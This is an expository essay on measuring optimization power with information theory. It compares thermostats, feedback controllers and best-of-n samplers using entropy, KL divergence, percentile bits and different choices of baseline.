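A thermostat can gather its information over time. The on–off thermostat in the first section reduced the entropy of the room's temperature by 2 bits compared with a stuck heater. A single on–off choice can carry at most 1 bit about the temperature, so the thermostat must rely on a series of actions or on the room's tendency to settle.

However, repeated readings can provide overlapping information. Suppose the sensor with a signal-to-noise ratio of 99 measures an unchanged temperature twice, with independent errors. The average of the two readings has half the error variance, so together they supply $\tfrac12\log_2(1+198)$, or 3.82 bits. The second reading adds only 0.50 bits to the first reading's 3.32.

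Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, explain how to count in such cases. If $X_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $C_k$ the action, the entropy reduction that information makes possible over $M$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{M} I(X_k;C_k\mid C_{k-1},\dots,C_1).$$

Each term counts only what the latest action reveals about the state beyond what earlier actions revealed. If the system's state at each step is independent of its past, the terms are the same as for separate, single corrections. A room, by contrast, changes slowly, so most of the thermostat's 1,440 daily readings add very little.

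A fall in entropy may not be what the controller's owner wants, and other benefits can have a different relation to information. Cao and Feito discuss a device called a feedback flashing ratchet, in which a controller switches a periodic force field on and off to turn the random jiggling of tiny particles into motion in one direction. Before each decision, it measures whether the field would push the particles forward on balance, which is at most 1 bit. For one or a few particles, calculations give these limits on the improvement over open-loop control:

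$$v_{\text{closed}}-v_{\text{open}}\le C_1\sqrt I,\qquad P_{\text{closed}}-P_{\text{open}}\le C_2 I.$$

Here $v$ is the flow of particles, $P$ is now the power output, and the constants depend on the device. Cutting the information per measurement to a quarter halves the limit on the extra flow but quarters the limit on the extra power.

A sensor that answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ supplies roughly $2.9\varepsilon^2$ bits when $\varepsilon$ is small. The excess of right decisions over wrong ones is $2\varepsilon$, so it grows as the square root of the information. The first small amount of information about the question therefore adds more right decisions than the same amount added later.

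### Information just to stand still

A room is stable even without a controller, but an unstable system keeps producing new uncertainty, so its controller has to observe it continually.

Suppose a machine's distance from its target doubles every second unless the controller acts. If we know only that the machine is somewhere in a 10-centimetre interval, that interval will be 20 centimetres long a second later. The controller can move the interval but can't shrink it. A sensor that supplies $R$ bits divides the interval into $2^R$ equal parts and shows which part the machine is in. At 1 bit per second, the sensor halves the interval as fast as the machine doubles it, so its length stays the same. Any higher average rate shrinks it toward zero.

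In general, if a linear system multiplies deviations by $a$ in each step, the interval shrinks only if $2^R>|a|$. With several independent directions of motion, each with its own growth factor $\lambda_i$, the **data-rate theorem** requires

$$R>\sum_{|\lambda_i|>1}\log_2|\lambda_i|$$

bits per step on average. For growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the requirement is $1+0.58$, or just over 1.58 bits. The direction that shrinks by itself earns no credit, because certainty in that direction does nothing to stop the uncertainty in the other two from growing.

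For the stick balanced on a hand, small deviations grow as $e^{pt}$, so the person needs more than $p/\ln 2$ bits per second. This is 4.5 bits per second for a one-metre stick and 14.3 for a ten-centimetre one. (The same $p$ determines the unavoidable amplification in Bode's integral.)

Meeting the data-rate requirement keeps the system from running away, but how closely the system stays to its target also depends on outside disturbances. Let a gust of wind shift the doubling machine each second by an unpredictable amount within a 1-centimetre range. If $w$ is the width of the interval just before a reading, its width before the next one is

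$$w'=\frac{2w}{2^R}+1.$$

The interval grows by a centimetre every second at 1 bit per second. It settles at 2 centimetres at 2 bits per second, 1.33 centimetres at 3 bits and 1.002 centimetres at 10 bits, so most of the benefit comes from the first few bits above the minimum. No rate can get it below 1 centimetre, because the latest gust always arrives after the latest reading.

Touchette and Lloyd used the same interval argument for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. Their example is the logistic map,

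$$x_{n+1}=r\,x_n(1-x_n),$$

and the controller can only nudge $r$ by a small amount at each step. If every available nudge stretches small intervals by a factor of at least $2^{\lambda}$ on average, the best open-loop controller still adds $\lambda$ bits of uncertainty per step. A closed-loop controller must therefore observe at least $\lambda$ bits per step simply to cancel that growth. In the 2004 paper's simulation, with $r$ near 3.78, the controller held $x$ close to an unstable point at 0.7355. Deviations near that point grow by a factor of 1.78 per step, which requires at least 0.83 bits. The controller ran from step 50 to step 150, and the chaotic motion returned as soon as it stopped.

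### A password worth a million bits

John Wentworth, a researcher in the theory of agents, conjectured that one bit of observation can never add more than one bit of optimization, as the examples so far might suggest. His precise definition of optimization differs from a fall in entropy. An agent receives a randomly chosen goal $G$, makes an observation $O$ that is independent of the goal, takes an action $A$, and produces an outcome $Y$. Its optimization power is the largest possible value of $I(G;Y)$, the amount that an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. As with empowerment in the first section, reliable access to eight distinguishable outcomes counts as 3 bits.

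The conjecture holds for the switch. If an agent can't see the switch's position, the outcome is 50–50 whether or not the agent flips it, and is independent of the goal. Seeing the position lets the agent produce whichever outcome is the goal, so one bit of observation allows exactly one bit of optimization.

An example with a password refutes the conjecture. Suppose a computer has a random 50-bit password and accepts a million-bit message with each login attempt. It stores the message if the password is right and only zeros if it is wrong. An agent that has seen the password can store any message it likes, so its optimization power is about a million bits. An agent that hasn't seen the password has to guess, and succeeds once in $2^{50}$ attempts. Since the zeros show when an attempt has failed, this agent's power is about a million divided by $2^{50}$ bits.

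| Password bits observed | Optimization power in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.000000001 |
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 977 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

Each further bit of the password that the agent observes doubles its power, so the last bit adds half a million bits of power. This gain grows without limit as the message gets longer. Doubling isn't a general rule, though. With the switch, observing one bit raises the power from 0 to 1, which no multiplication could do. An agent that observes nothing still gets the result it wants from the switch half the time, but an onlooker can't tell on which occasions it does.

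One objection to the counterexample is that the agent needs to know far more than the password. It has to know that the computer exists, where to type and what the computer does with a message. But this knowledge concerns the fixed rules of the situation, and the conjecture is only about observations of what varies. A stronger objection is that someone had to build the computer so that 50 bits controlled a million, and most systems aren't built that way. This limits how often we should expect a small observation to allow such a large effect, but the conjecture still fails as a general law.

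### Why both results stand

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem applies to the password too. Let the state consist of the password and a million-bit memory with random contents, and suppose that a wrong password now leaves the memory unchanged. An agent that knows the password can overwrite the memory with one fixed message, which removes a million bits of entropy. But the theorem's open-loop maximum includes starting distributions in which the password is always the same, and a blind agent that always enters that password also removes a million bits. The limit for an agent with 50 bits of information is therefore 1,000,050 bits. Since the limit is a million bits even for an agent with no information, the theorem doesn't show that the agent must have seen the password.

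The two results measure different things. Overwriting the memory with the same message every time greatly reduces entropy, but it serves only one goal and scores zero on Wentworth's measure. The difference in baselines matters even more here. If we measured the fall in entropy against the best blind agent facing a random password, observing 50 bits would again gain about a million.

If we instead gave Wentworth's measure the generous baseline, where the blind agent faces whichever value of the observation suits it best, the conjecture would be trivially true. An informed agent's average power can't exceed its power at the most favourable value, and a blind agent that always faces that value can match it. This baseline is therefore useless for measuring the value of a sensor, because observation would never show a gain over it.

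There is also a blind baseline that faces the actual situation and still gives one bit per bit. Take the controller's actions, keep how often it uses each one, and shuffle them so that they no longer depend on the state. If $P$ is the distribution of outcomes with the real controller and $P_{\text{shuffled}}$ the distribution after shuffling, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{shuffled}})\le I(X;C).$$

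The proof compares complete records of the state, the action and the outcome in the two cases. The state has the same probabilities in both, and the system responds to each action in the same way. Only the action's probability differs, being $p(c\mid x)$ in one case and $p(c)$ in the other. The KL divergence between the two distributions of records is therefore the average of $\log_2\big(p(c\mid x)/p(c)\big)$, which is the mutual information between state and action. Ignoring everything except the outcome can't increase the divergence.

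For the agent that overwrites the memory, shuffling means entering a random password. The chance of the desired outcome falls from 1 to $2^{-50}$, so the divergence is 50 bits, the same as the information in the password. KL divergence measures how unlikely the outcome was, so it doesn't depend on the million bits of memory that changed.

The same inequality applies to the letter sampler. Its action is to choose one of sixteen drafts based on their scores. After shuffling, it sends a random draft, which is the ordinary baseline for best-of-n. Without ties, the choice contains 4 bits of information about the drafts, and the divergence of 2.65 bits is within that limit.

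### Aiming at a particular outcome

A theorem about entropy can give full marks to a policy that brings about the wrong outcome. In August 2026, a fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that works on the theory of agents, published a version that measures how close the agent comes to a goal distribution $g$ over outcomes. The agent's loss is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(g\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big),$$

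the divergence of its outcomes from the goal, averaged over the states of the world. The loss is zero only if the agent achieves the goal distribution in every state.

In the example, an agent faces weather that is equally likely to be wet or dry. It can go out with or without an umbrella, or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with the umbrella in wet weather or without it in dry weather, and the goal is to succeed every time. A blind agent does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It then succeeds half the time in either weather, so its loss is 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella would succeed as often overall, but the loss would be infinite because the agent would never succeed in dry weather.

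An agent that always equips itself correctly has no loss and must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. We can show this by shuffling its actions as before and comparing the real and shuffled outcomes separately for wet and dry weather. The divergence between them, averaged over the weather, can't exceed the agent's information. Because the real outcomes match the goal exactly, this average equals the shuffled agent's loss. The shuffled agent is blind, and every blind agent has a loss of at least 1 bit, so the original agent must have at least 1 bit of information.

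When the agent makes mistakes, its improvement over the best blind agent can exceed the information in its actions. Suppose it takes the right equipment 99% of the time in either weather. Its loss is 0.014 bits, which is 0.986 bits lower than the best blind agent's, but its actions contain only 0.919 bits of information about the weather. The Dovetail theorem includes a correction term for this difference, and still guarantees that an agent with a lower loss than every blind agent has some information.

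The entropy theorem guarantees nothing in this case. A blind agent that stays at home always fails, so it removes all 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will succeed, and does so open-loop. The agent with the umbrella removes only 0.919 bits because it occasionally gets wet, so by this standard it appears to need no information about the weather.

The new version can also handle goals that involve randomness. A good poker player has to sometimes bluff and sometimes fold with the same hand. A player who always did one or the other would have outcomes with less entropy but would be easier to beat.

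The best blind loss is also easier to find than the open-loop maximum, which requires a search over every starting distribution. One can start with a blind agent that chooses all actions equally often, then repeatedly multiply each action's probability by the average ratio of its success rate to that of the current mixture, where success means producing the desired outcome. In the umbrella example, each action starts at one third. Taking the umbrella succeeds three times as often as the mixture in wet weather and never succeeds in dry weather, so its average ratio is 1.5 and its probability rises to one half. Going out without an umbrella also rises to one half, and staying at home falls to zero. These probabilities are optimal after one round. Other problems take longer, but the loss converges to the minimum as long as some action can produce each desired outcome in each state.

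### Information in the control rule

A thermostat's rule can also contain information about the world before its sensor takes any readings. Turning the heater on below 20 °C works in a room where heaters warm the air, but it would make the room even colder if heaters cooled the air. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information such a rule contains about the environment in which it is optimal.

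Their environment has $n$ states and $m$ possible actions. For each state and action, a set of probabilities determines the next state. A control rule, or policy, assigns one action to each state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. Someone who initially considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely then learns which policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues prove that this person gains exactly

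$$\log_2 m^n=n\log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment.

For a room with eight temperature bands and a heater that is either on or off, there are 256 policies, and the optimal one provides 8 bits. To prove this, we swap the effects of "on" and "off" in one temperature band, which turns a room where one policy is best into a room where another is best. Such swaps connect all 256 policies and preserve the volume of any set of rooms. Rooms where two policies tie for best have zero volume. Each policy is therefore optimal in 1/256 of the possible rooms, and learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities to that fraction.

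The answer is the same for any goal that rewards some states more than others. The owner can want 16 °C or 20 °C, and the rewards can count equally over a long period or lose value with time. The answer also holds when only a single step counts, provided every state is a possible starting point. The 8 bits are a small part of a full description of the room, which takes 112 independent probabilities. An optimal policy shows which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is than the others.

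These bits are about how the room responds to the heater, whereas the bits in the earlier theorems were about the room's temperature at a given moment. A thermostat needs both kinds. If its sensor breaks, its rule still suits the room, but it has no temperature reading to determine which line of the rule applies.

The figure of 8 bits also assumes complete ignorance at the start. Harwood and colleagues extend the proof to other starting beliefs, provided that relabeling the actions doesn't change them. The beliefs of an engineer who knows that heaters add heat don't meet this condition. The engineer could guess most or all of the optimal policy from the 20 °C target alone, and so would learn almost nothing from seeing it. The theorem also assumes an exactly optimal, deterministic policy without memory, and a sensor that shows the full state. How much information a nearly optimal policy must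 contain is a more relevant question for real thermostats, and it is still open.

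## Which baseline should count as no optimization?

Only selectors seem to come with a baseline. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski calls measuring a selector fairly objective and measuring a controller very subjective, because a controller takes only one path and someone has to decide what the alternatives would have been. The controller's goal can also be uncertain. A thermostat's target is set on a dial, but a plant has no apparent target, so an observer has to infer one.

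### Switching the loop off

An engineer can often estimate the missing baseline by leaving the heater on a fixed setting for a few weeks and measuring what happens. The engineer can't observe the same afternoon both with and without feedback control, but averages over similar weeks are enough for a comparison.

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a similar point with a robot that tidies rooms. The robot's builder believes that an untouched room has a one in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies one. Another reader objected that, to someone who knew everything about the world, only one outcome would be possible and there would be nothing to compare it with. The first commenter replied that one could instead run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot. This answers the objection in principle,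 but the experiment is slow. Estimating a chance of one in 2,048 takes many thousands of rooms, and a builder who guessed one in 64 instead would report 6 bits for the same robot.

Some loops also can't be switched off safely. Without its controller, the X-29's nose would swing away from level faster and faster, so the baseline error would depend mainly on how long the engineer waited before measuring it.

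Removing the optimizer can reverse the sign of the score. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan imagines playing Go well and trying to win, unaware that the master Shin Jinseo is behind him and will take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by this baseline he is optimizing to lose. Similarly, if a house has a mediocre thermostat and an excellent backup, removing the first would improve temperature control. The engineer has to unplug both, and must decide what counts as the optimizer to know what else to unplug.

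Choosing a baseline is harder when it exists only in someone's beliefs. A comment under *Optimisation Measures* (2023) quotes Demski on Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives him to an airport through an unfamiliar city. The natural baseline is a friend who turns at random at each junction. Yudkowsky believes his friend knows the way, so he expects to reach the airport whichever turns the friend takes. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that the friend is competent and keep all his other beliefs. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector", and would therefore have to find the optimizer before measuring it.

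### The sampler's baseline is a choice too

Best-of-n looks more objective because we have always compared the winner with a single draft from the same language model. Suppose single drafts average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10, so that best-of-16 averages 77.7. If we switch to a better model whose drafts average 70 with the same spread, best-of-16 rises to 87.7. Its KL divergence from the single-draft baseline is still 2.65 bits, because the baseline has improved by as much as the result. The KL divergence therefore doesn't reflect the improvement in the model, even though the new model's single drafts are about as good as the old model's best-of-4.

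If we keep the old model as the baseline, the KL divergence between the two distributions of marks is 5.9 bits. If the baseline is random typing, the score is thousands of bits, and selection accounts for at most 4 of them in any letter. Counting every possible outcome once still involves a choice, because someone has to decide what is possible. Another comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways, so that anything that obeys the laws of physics gets an excellent score.

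So a sampler's score is objective only after we decide to treat the language model as part of the situation and the choice among drafts as the optimization. We have to make the same kind of decision for a controller, but it is less obvious what belongs to the situation and what counts as optimization.

### Five baselines for one thermostat

In the room from the first section, a heater stuck on one setting leaves the temperature equally likely to be anywhere from 15 to 23 °C. Suppose the room is then 15–19 °C during the twelve hours of night and 19–23 °C during the day, with the exact temperature depending on the weather. Suppose also that the stuck heater adds 3 degrees, full power adds 10, and the thermostat always keeps the room within 1 degree of 20 °C.

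If we record only whether the room is within that range, percentile bits and KL divergence give the same score, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the time the room would be within the range under the baseline.

| Baseline | Room temperature (°C) | Time within 1 degree | Thermostat's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 12–20 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Off or full power, by a coin toss each day | 12–20 or 22–30 | 1/16 | 4 bits |
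| Off or full power, by a coin toss each minute | 17–25 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Constant power | 15–23 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Best timed schedule | 18–22 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The two random baselines differ because the walls average out heating set by a coin toss every minute, but not heating set by one toss for a whole day. A "random action" baseline must therefore specify how often the action changes. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) suggests comparing agents with a reference agent, such as one that always takes a "null action". For a heater, the null action might be switching off or keeping the present setting, and the thermostat's score differs by 1 bit between the two.

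The heater-off baseline is also the most sensitive to the weather. If it is 2 degrees colder outside, the unheated room never gets within a degree of the target, so the thermostat's score is infinite. The other scores stay the same, as long as someone adjusts the timed schedule to the season.

The best schedule adds 6 degrees at night and 2 during the day, which centres both ranges on 20 °C. The thermostat's 3 bits over an unheated room therefore consist of 1 bit for supplying steady heat, 1 for timing it and 1 for responding to the weather. Each baseline is correct for a different question. The tenant cares about all 3 bits, although only the response to the weather requires a sensor.

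### The bottle cap

Filan argued earlier, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), against calling something an optimizer merely because some quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were absent or doing something random. His counterexample, which he credits to Demski, is a bottle cap. It makes water much more likely to stay in the bottle, but it is only a rigid object that someone designed for this purpose. If an open bottle in a backpack would keep its water on one day in a thousand, the cap scores 10 bits, far more than the thermostat gets from any baseline in the table.

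The best open-loop baseline removes this credit. A cap does the same thing whatever the water does, so it is itself an open-loop policy and can't improve on the best one. It scores zero, while the thermostat keeps its 1 bit. (This is an improvement over the best schedule for one particular room. The open-loop term in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers every possible starting distribution.)

Demski suggested in *Selection vs Control* that someone could invent a measure of "control power". It would give a low score to objects like bottle caps, however well designed, and a high score to things that set up complicated feedback loops, even if they never search through options. He gave no formula, but the gain over the best open-loop policy has both properties. This baseline also works for the sampler, because a sampler that can't see the marks can do no better than send a random draft, which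 is the usual baseline for best-of-n.

Someone who knows the house has carefully optimized the best schedule, so a baseline based on it means "no feedback", not "no optimization". If the weather became perfectly predictable, the best schedule would match the thermostat, and the thermostat's score would fall to zero even though the device and its results hadn't changed. It is also unclear what information a schedule may use. Suppose someone resets the timer each morning using a weather forecast, which reduces the unpredictable range from 4 degrees to 2. The room then stays within a degree of the target and the thermostat scores zero, but a forecast is arguably information about the state of the system, which an open-loop policy isn't allowed to use.

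The open-loop baseline also fails on Filan's second example, his liver. Without a working liver he would die and stop earning money, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. A liver that worked to a fixed schedule, whatever the state of his blood, might well kill him too, so the gain over open-loop action includes some of his income. A commenter proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of some system, have at least two ways of affecting it, and use what it senses to choose between them in a way that tends to increase the objective. The liver senses the blood but not the bank account, so it passes this test for the blood only. The test identifies what a feedback loop optimizes, but doesn't measure how strongly.

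### What percentile bits leave out

People who agree on a baseline can still disagree about how to score the result, since percentile bits don't measure the size of a gain. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI risk, pointed out that an AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and said he wouldn't fear such an AI.

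*Optimisation Measures* proves with a three-outcome example that averaging the scores can even put two optimizers in the wrong order. Suppose a single draft is equally likely to be worth 0, 3 or 4 points. One optimizer always sends a 3-point letter, and another is equally likely to send a 0-point or a 4-point one. The first averages 3 points and 0.58 percentile bits. The second averages 2 points but 0.79 percentile bits, because a 4-point letter scores 1.58 bits.

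Percentile bits also don't reliably measure difficulty. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared subtraction with finding the true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. If each problem has one right answer among a million candidates, solving either one scores about 20 bits. But a pocket calculator can subtract, while no one knows an efficient general method for the logical problem.

Participants in the same thread discussed the complaint that the measure ignores resources. One replied that it includes them indirectly, because an AI scores zero if it has a year to produce something or be destroyed and spends the whole year on an exhaustive search without producing anything. But then ten minutes and ten years of exhaustive search get different scores. The answer given in the thread was to score the whole system, including its hardware and power supply. Best-of-8 and best-of-a-million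 are then different optimizers, even though they use the same algorithm.

### Measures based on value

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include value by replacing the baseline probability of doing at least this well with a share of the baseline's expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2\frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)}q(y)\,\big(u(y)-u_{\min}\big)}{\sum_y q(y)\,\big(u(y)-u_{\min}\big)}.$$

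If eight equally likely outcomes are worth 0 to 7 points, the best one accounts for 7 of the 28 total points, so reaching it scores 2 bits instead of the usual 3. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to every utility, doesn't change the score.

However, the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can never happen. If we add an impossible outcome worth minus one million, the eight real outcomes become almost equally good by comparison, and the score for the best one returns to nearly 3 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the score approaches ordinary percentile bits, rather than becoming arbitrarily low as the post says it can. The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. The post's premise was that the second-best of three outcomes should score higher if it is nearly as good as the best, but it scores 0 bits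 however good it is, because the worst outcome adds nothing to the total.

*Optimisation Measures* explains why a better formula is hard to find. It requires a measure to change continuously, be independent of the units and zero point of utility, be zero when expected utility stays the same, and rise when expected utility rises. The score of a gamble between two results must also be the average of their scores. The post proves that any such measure is the gain in expected utility, expressed in some unit. For instance, dividing the thermostat's 1.6-degree reduction in average error by the 5-degree difference between a room at 15 °C and one at 20 °C gives about a third. The result is the same in Fahrenheit, but using 10 °C instead of 15 °C as the reference point would halve it.

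Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposes a score that drops the averaging rule for gambles. It is the smallest KL divergence from the baseline needed to reach at least the same expected utility. His post averages the log-ratio over baseline outcomes, but we can apply the idea to the KL divergence used so far, which averages over optimized outcomes. For normally distributed marks, best-of-16 then scores 2.25 bits instead of 2.65, because the rest of its divergence comes only from narrowing the distribution. The thermostat in the first section scores 1.56 bits instead of 2. The score leaves out changes that don't raise expected utility, but it can't give single outcomes scores that average to the score of the whole procedure, and it still needs a baseline.

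### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, whose conjecture about observations failed in the password example, also found a way to express utility in bits. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* presents it, any utility function on a finite set of outcomes defines a probability distribution,

$$M(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}.$$

An ideal code for this distribution uses $-\log_2 M(x)$ bits to describe outcome $x$, and this length equals a constant minus $u(x)$. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the expected length of the outcome's description in this code.

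If each degree Celsius of error lowers the tenant's utility by one unit, it adds one bit to the description of the room's temperature, and the thermostat shortens the average description by 1.6 bits. If the tenant measures error in Fahrenheit and still counts one unit per degree, the saving becomes 2.9 bits, although the thermostat and the tenant's preferences haven't changed. The equivalence between utility and description length is exact, but the bits can't serve as a common scale because they are units of utility, and nothing determines how large one person's unit is compared with another's.

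### An ordering instead of utilities

Alex Altair takes the opposite approach in *Draft* (2023), an unfinished introduction to optimization. He uses no utilities, only a ranking of states and a probability distribution over them. He calls a state's percentile score its "absolute optimization" and defines optimization over time as the later state's score minus the earlier one's. With the stuck heater as the baseline, a room at 16 °C scores 0.19 bits and a room at 19 °C scores 2 bits, so warming the room from 16 °C to 19 °C counts as 1.81 bits.

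Subtracting the starting state's score gives an unchanged state a score of zero, which fixes the problem that a random outcome has a positive percentile score. But a room that warms up by itself in the morning sun also scores 1.81 bits, while a thermostat that holds the room at 20 °C through a freezing night scores zero. Subtracting the starting state's score therefore can't replace a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

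Altair says that the probability distribution depends on what one wants to measure against. He imagines probes landing on a foggy planet and all rolling toward the same spot. This would surprise someone who expects flat ground, but not someone who knows there is a crater.

Giving up utilities also makes some comparisons impossible. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* describes one agent that reaches the best or the third-best state with equal probability, and another that reaches the second-best 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. A ranking alone isn't enough to tell which agent does better. Nor is it enough to average a thermostat's performance over a day, though it is enough to identify the worst or median moment. Converting ranks to percentile bits makes averages possible, but then the optimizer is maximizing a numerical reward after all.

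### Recovery from disturbances

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), defines optimization by robustness instead of improbability. His "optimizing system" tends to move from a broad range of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer.

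The bottle cap fails this test because a water molecule outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in. A thermostat and its room pass, since the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. But a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also passes, even though it has no sensor. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over obstacles makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance, though cutting one of the robot's wires could stop it from helping. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by Dovetail Research, also counts such simple cases as optimizers, but says that no formal definition is generally accepted.

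Flint treats the optimizer and its surroundings as a single system, which avoids the problem of removing the optimizer. He thinks asking whether a liver is the part doing the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. As a result, his test can't isolate the thermostat's contribution. Without a thermostat, the room still drifts reliably toward the outdoor temperature, so under his test it is an optimizing system with a different target.

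Robustness also has no single scale, because a system can withstand large disturbances of one kind but only small ones of another. If someone ruins one of the sampler's sixteen draft letters before it chooses, it still sends the best of the other fifteen. But the sampler does nothing to correct the result if someone replaces the chosen letter, whereas a thermostat keeps taking readings and can respond to later disturbances.

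## What happens when a controller and a sampler are scored on the same scales?

In one example, a good thermostat is about as strong as best-of-16 when measured at a single moment. Over a hundred hours, the same thermostat can be as strong as best-of-a-million, best-of-$10^{22}$, or best-of-3 repeated every hour, depending on the scale.

Let $x(t)$ be the number of degrees by which a well-insulated room misses its target temperature at hour $t$, and let it change by the rule

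$$x(t+1)=0.995\,x(t)+u(t)+w(t).$$

Here $w$ is the weather's random push, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 degree and independent from hour to hour, and $u$ is the push from a heater that can also cool. The baseline is the room with the heater off, where half a percent of any error fades each hour while the weather adds more. The variance settles where $V=0.995^2V+1$, which gives 100.25, or a standard deviation of about 10 degrees. The thermostat reads the temperature exactly and sets $u=-0.995x$. This cancels everything left over from earlier hours, so only the latest push remains and the standard deviation is 1 degree.

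### At a single moment

For comparison, the sampler has several identical unheated rooms, each with independent weather, and picks the room closest to the target.

The thermostat reduces the error by a factor of 10.01, so entropy again falls by 3.32 bits. The KL divergence is half a nat lower than the natural logarithm of that factor, apart from a tiny correction:

$$\ln 10.01-\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100.25}\right)=1.81\text{ nats},$$

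or 2.61 bits. Best-of-16 has 1.835 nats and best-of-15 has 1.775. The thermostat's average percentile score is 4.57 bits, just below the 4.59 of best-of-13. Its room is closer to the target than an unheated one 93.7% of the time, which is almost exactly the win rate of best-of-15.

So every scale places the thermostat between best-of-13 and best-of-16. The scales still differ slightly because the distributions have different shapes. The closest of sixteen rooms is within a tenth of a degree of the target 12% of the time, compared with 8% for the thermostat's room, but it is also more than 3 degrees off five times as often. Percentile bits heavily reward near-perfect temperatures, so a smaller sampler is enough to match the thermostat. Root-mean-square error rewards them less, and on that scale the thermostat matches best-of-16, which has an error of 1.02 degrees.

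A tenant who could move every hour to the best of sixteen unheated rooms would therefore be about as comfortable as one with a thermostat. But the tenant with the thermostat stays in one room, and a fair comparison has to account for that.

### The KL divergence of a whole path

**Path KL** is the KL divergence between the distribution of complete temperature records with the thermostat and the distribution without it. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. Path KL is therefore the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the temperatures the thermostat produces.

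Given the present error $x$, the next error is normally distributed with mean $0.995x$ without the thermostat and mean zero with it. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases. By the earlier formula for two normal distributions of equal width, the divergence is $u^2/2 = (0.995x)^2/2$. Since $x^2$ averages 1 when the thermostat is working, the average divergence is $0.995^2/2$, or 0.495 nats per hour. Over 100 hours, starting with the room already under control, the total is 49.5 nats.

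In **KL control**, this divergence is the cost of acting. In Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), an agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. Its total cost is a cost for being in undesirable states plus the KL divergence between the probabilities it chose and the passive ones, which apply if it does nothing. In one example, a coin toss has a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin fair gives an average cost of 0.5. Making tails certain gives a cost of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, all from the divergence. The lowest total cost is 0.38, which the agent achieves by reducing the chance of heads to 27%.

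The optimal probabilities are the passive ones weighted by $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the expected future cost of each state. Soft best-of-n reweights whole letters in much the same way. Todorov calls KL divergence a natural measure of how large an action is, but he also used it because it turns a hard optimization problem into a linear equation. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, his method approximated the shortest routes about five times as fast as standard dynamic programming. This convenience is a good reason to use KL divergence as a cost, but it isn't evidence that KL divergence measures the strength of control.

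*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applies the same idea to whole trajectories. The total cost is the path KL plus the average cost of the states along the way, and the best distribution of paths is the uncontrolled one tilted by $e^{-\text{cost}}$. When the noise is normal, the path KL becomes control engineers' usual quadratic penalty on effort, $u^2/2\nu$ per step, where $\nu$ is the variance of the noise. An engineer normally chooses how heavily to penalize effort, but here the noise determines it. If the weather's pushes were half as large, the penalty for the same push from the heater would be four times as large, because the weather alone would produce such a shift far more rarely. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the penalty, since $u^2$ and $\nu$ grow by the same factor.

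Path KL also depends heavily on how fast the controller corrects an error. If the thermostat is turned on when the room is 10 degrees off, it removes the whole error in an hour. That takes $9.95^2/2$, or 49.5 nats, as much as holding the temperature steady for the next hundred hours. Spreading the correction over ten hours makes each push about a tenth as large and each hour's path KL about a hundredth as large, for a total of 4.7 nats. Over a hundred hours, the room's own drift helps, and bringing the average error to zero takes only 0.29 nats.

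Erwin Schrödinger asked for the most probable paths of moving particles, a problem that amounts to finding the least control needed to get from one distribution of states to another. *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems* uses this minimum to measure how hard it is for a brain to change from one state of activity to another.

### Selecting whole paths

Suppose the sampler now has to choose one unheated room for all 100 hours, after seeing every room's complete record. For best-of-n to reach 49.5 nats, $\ln n$ has to be about 50.5, so $n$ is about $10^{22}$.

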